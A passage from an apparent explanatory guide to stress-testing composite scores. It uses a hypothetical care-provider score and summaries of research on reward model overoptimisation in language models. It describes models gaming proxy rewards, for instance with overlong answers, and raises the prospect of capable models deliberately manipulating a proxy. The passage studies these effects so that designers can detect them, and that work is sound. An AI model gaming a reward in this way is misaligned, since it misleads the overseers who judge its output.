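As the floor rises, C overtakes B at 0.056, the value found earlier, but doesn't overtake A until 0.267. A therefore stays first under any small floor, but the order of B and C depends on the floor chosen. The score fails if the designer can't explain why the floor should be above or below the value at which two scores tie.

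To test the choice of multiplication, the designer can lower the exponent p of the power mean from 1 in small steps and record each change in the ranking. Here the ranking changes only once, when A overtakes B at about p = 0.77. Somebody who considers any p from 0.5 to −1 reasonable can trust the ranking A, B, C. Somebody who also considers 0.9 reasonable can't tell from the data whether A or B is better.

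*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) turns this test into a score. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues had rated OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 from 0 to 100 in ten areas of ability, including mathematics and memory, and averaged the ratings for each model. Fourati instead calculates the power mean of the ratings for every p from −1 to 1 and averages those means.

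| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean (p = 0) should be 0 rather than 16. The 16 comes from a floor of 0.000001, which prevents a zero score from making the mean 0. This result is consistent with applying the floor to scores from 0 to 1. The paper's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, where the same floor would give a geometric mean of about 10.

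| Floor, as a share of the maximum score | GPT-5's geometric mean | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 36 |
| 0.0001% | 16 | 24 |
| None | 0 | 22 |

Averaging over many exponents makes the result less sensitive to tiny floors, but a floor of 1%, which is modest for a psychological test, still raises the result by half. The range of exponents matters even more. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would give GPT-5 about 46, because its curve is close to zero for nearly every negative p.

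Fourati defends the figure of 24 partly by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, since the two percentages measure different things and another range of exponents would have removed the resemblance. The curve is more useful because it shows that GPT-5's score depends heavily on how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. A table of the ten scores shows why. In one of the paper's scenarios, raising only the memory score, from 0 to 30, increases the arithmetic mean from 58 to 61 and the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

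### Score an option that does nothing

A provider that makes no visits has an efficiency of zero, but it never mistreats anyone and is perfectly steady. If the marking scheme gives it full marks for ethics and stability, it scores (0, 1, 1). The table compares it with the other options, using the gate described earlier, ethics × (1 + efficiency + stability)/3.

| Rule | Does nothing | A | B | C |
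|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| Gate, ethics first | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.048 | 0.570 |
| Product, zeros become 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.216 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Product | 0 | 0.216 | 0.045 | 0 |

The average and the gate both fail, since they rank the idle provider first. The plain product puts idleness last, level with C.

But the product also ranks B above doing nothing, and a city may well prefer no service to an abusive one. When the factors are between 0 and 1, their product can't be negative, so no provider can score below the idle one. If some providers do more harm than good, the city needs a separate rule to exclude them.

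The designer should also calculate the score for a provider that does almost nothing. If efficiency means output per unit of cost, a carer who sees one undemanding patient a month, kindly and at low cost, could score close to 1 on all three factors. Adding a factor for the number of patients would fix this.

### Draw all the choices at random

Varying one choice at a time can miss cases where two choices matter only in combination. For composite indicators, statisticians including Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli have promoted varying all the choices at once. The analyst sets a range of plausible values for every debatable choice, such as the weights, the formula and the floor, and for the likely measurement errors. A computer then draws a value for each at random, recalculates the ranking and repeats this thousands of times.

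Uncertainty analysis reports how much the results vary, for example by giving the range of ranks that each provider gets in 90% of the draws. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much of the variation comes from each choice. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one of the choices, that choice's share of the variance is

Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at each of its values in turn, averages Y over all the other choices each time, and takes the variance of those averages. The shares usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder comes from interactions between choices.

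With A, B and C, one can go through a small version by hand. Suppose there are three choices, each with two equally likely values:

- the formula is the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean;
- the three factors have equal weights, or ethics has half the total weight and the others a quarter each;
- inspectors read B's ethics as 0.02 or 0.08.

Of the eight combinations, A comes first in the four that use the geometric mean, B in the two that use the arithmetic mean with equal weights, and C in the two that use the arithmetic mean with extra weight on ethics. B's rank ranges from first to last, so any published version of it should include a warning.

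| Source of variation | B's score | Whether B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 75% | 33% |
| Weights | 16% | 33% |
| Reading of B's ethics | 6% | 0% |
| Interactions | 3% | 33% |

Better inspections would make B's score slightly more certain but would not help decide between A and B. The city has to settle on a formula and weights first. The shares also depend on the ranges the analyst allows. If the arithmetic mean were not on the list, A would win every time, and the ranking would look much more certain.

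A country's rank on an environmental index can depend heavily on the weights. Pinar (2022), cited in *Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023), tried alternative weights on the Environmental Performance Index, which covers about 180 countries. Other weights would have moved 67 countries by at least 30 places and 37 by at least 50.

Stevens et al. compared the rankings of 114 countries in ten environmental indices. They used Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. τ was −0.48 between the 2018 editions of the Environmental Performance Index and the ecological footprint per person. Apart from ties, the two indices therefore rated the same country as better in only about a quarter of pairs. With ranks scaled from 0 to 100, a country's two ranks differed by an average of 45 points, compared with about 33 for two random rankings.

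The choice of indicators largely explained these disagreements, and the weighting method did not. Germany and New Zealand did best in indices that included indicators of human health or environmental policy, such as access to clean water, while Mongolia and Niger did best in indices limited to the natural environment. Drawing random weights for a fixed list of indicators would have missed much of this. An analyst testing efficiency × ethics × stability should therefore also vary what counts as ethics, and try adding and removing whole factors.

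### Pick the best of n

The tests so far treat the options as fixed. To see the effect of stronger selection for a high score, the tester can draw n candidates at random, pick the one with the highest score and evaluate it with an independent measure of the goal. The tester repeats this many times at each of several increasing values of n, then plots the averages of the score and the independent measure against n. The score fails if the independent measure falls while the score is still rising.

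Suppose 90% of the applicants for a care contract resemble A, 9% resemble B and report honestly, and 1% resemble B but falsely report an ethics score of 0.5. Each applicant in the last group has a reported product of 0.45 and a true product of 0.045.

| Applicants compared, n | Winner's reported product | Winner's true product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 0.219 | 0.211 |
| 10 | 0.238 | 0.200 |
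| 100 | 0.364 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 0.450 | 0.045 |

Comparing two applicants is better than taking one at random, because it usually rejects the honest abusers. As the number of applicants grows, so does the chance that at least one is a faker, and a faker always wins. A tester who stopped at ten applicants and compared the result only with a single random pick would see no harm.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments of this kind, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, to find out how hard one can optimise a language model's answers against a reward model before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge so many answers would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models,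 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then picked the best of n answers according to a proxy and checked the winner with the gold model.

To measure optimisation pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For the best of n, the divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones is

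KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, let u be the share of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over these best answers, which is log n + (n − 1)E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n, this equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The pressure is therefore 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000, and each tenfold increase in n eventually adds about 2.3.

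The expression assumes that no two candidates tie. Multiplying scores can produce many zeros, and choosing at random among tied candidates applies no selection pressure. If nearly all candidates score zero, even the best of 1,000 may be close to a random pick, so a flat curve would not show that the score is safe.

As Gao and colleagues raised n, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL, the change from the starting level followed the curve

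R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000, which is much better evidence than fitting a curve to all the data afterwards. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. For example, if answers are best at n = 19, the formula implies that they will be no better than random ones at an n of about 8,000.

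Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of KL, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore doubles the pressure the proxy can support but raises the best possible gain by only about 41%. Their theory assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of others, so the same data may allow a larger gain when good answers share recognisable features.

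### Choose the method and the measure

KL divergence isn't comparable between optimisation methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same change in the gold score. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. A developer who intends to train on a product should therefore also run the test with training, and plot the gold score against the product.

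A city has no gold model, so it needs some other independent measure, such as long private interviews with a random sample of patients. The measure shouldn't share data with the score. If both rely on the same questionnaire, coaching patients will raise both.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that a test of this kind doesn't need a reward model. It studies methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, and uses GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the independent measure. The answers again got better and then worse. Long answers are a familiar way to game such comparisons, but penalising them didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. A designer should therefore run the whole test again after closing a loophole.

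Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied such repeated corrections in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each of four rounds, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to judge new answers from the latest version of a small language model, trained a new proxy on these judgements, and then trained the language model on the proxy. The gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

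The best approach was to keep the data from every round and restart each time from the original language model. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model and trained its proxy on only a sample of the data, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This suggests that a city should add every trick providers have used to its test set and keep it there, and be wary of using conduct that the old score has already distorted as the baseline for measuring improvement.

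Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide large disagreements among the highest-scoring answers. In a care service, the tester should plot results for the worst-treated patients as well as the average.

### Measure the decline

Once the tester has a curve, they need to measure the decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) rescale the true reward so that the worst possible behaviour gets 0 and the best gets 1. Their main measure, the normalised drop height, is the difference between the true reward at maximum optimisation pressure and its highest value on the curve.

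In the example with the fakers, the worst true product is 0.045 and the best is 0.216. On the rescaled axis, the winner's true product falls from a peak of 0.97 to 0. It starts at 0.90, the level for choosing applicants at random, so most of the drop is a loss compared with random choice. Testers should report the change from both the peak and the start, because a goal that has fallen from its peak may still be well above its starting level.

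Karwowski and colleagues also tried four other measures. Three compare the curve before and after its peak, using its slope, its correlation with pressure or the area beneath it. The fourth uses the gap between training on the proxy and training on the true reward. In the example, choosing the best of 100 applicants by their true products would give 0.216 instead of 0.108, so half the attainable value is lost at that point. Karwowski and colleagues chose the simplest measure because all of them were strongly correlated.

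They found a drop in 19.3% of experiments on small artificial problems, such as finding a path across a grid. That rate depends on how they generated the problems and the faulty rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a care score would fail. They also devised a rule for stopping early, which needs an upper limit on how far the proxy's direction can differ from that of the true reward. The rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type of problem. A simpler option for the city is to compare no more applicants than it did at the peak of its own curve, provided that future applicants resemble those in the test.

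### Hire a team to cheat

Future applicants who know the formula may invent options that random draws would never produce. Gao and colleagues warn that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are. The last test therefore uses people or a capable AI system as the optimiser.

The city gives a team the full marking scheme and asks for the cheapest way to raise a provider's score tenfold. B suits this test because its efficiency and stability are already close to the maximum, so the team has to raise its ethics score from 0.05 to 0.5. A and C would need different targets, since A's product can rise at most 4.6-fold and C's is zero, which stays zero when multiplied by ten. At the prices in the earlier example, real improvement would cost €45,000 and coaching patients to answer the questionnaire would cost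 €15,000, so the team would choose coaching.

The city then asks people who don't know the score to judge the result. They could observe visits, or read detailed accounts of them, from before and after the change in random order, and say which service they would choose for a relative. If 20 judges have no preference, there is a 2% chance that 15 or more will pick the later service. The score fails the test if it rises tenfold and the judges don't clearly prefer the later service. The city can then close that loophole and ask for the next-cheapest way to raise the score, repeating the test until cheating costs more than improving the service.

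The judges need to see what patients experience, including things that no factor measures, such as whether the carer talks to them. If the judges see only the provider's own records, the team can fool them too.

A score that passes all these tests may still fail against a stronger search. If 1,000 random candidates include no successful trick, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates would use one. A test of that size would miss a trick that occurs once in 10,000 candidates about 90% of the time. A search through a million candidates would almost certainly find it, and training could then make it the normal behaviour. The team's result is limited in a similar way, because it gives only the cost of the cheapest trick those people found in the time they had. Providers whose income depends on the score will have years to look for a cheaper one.
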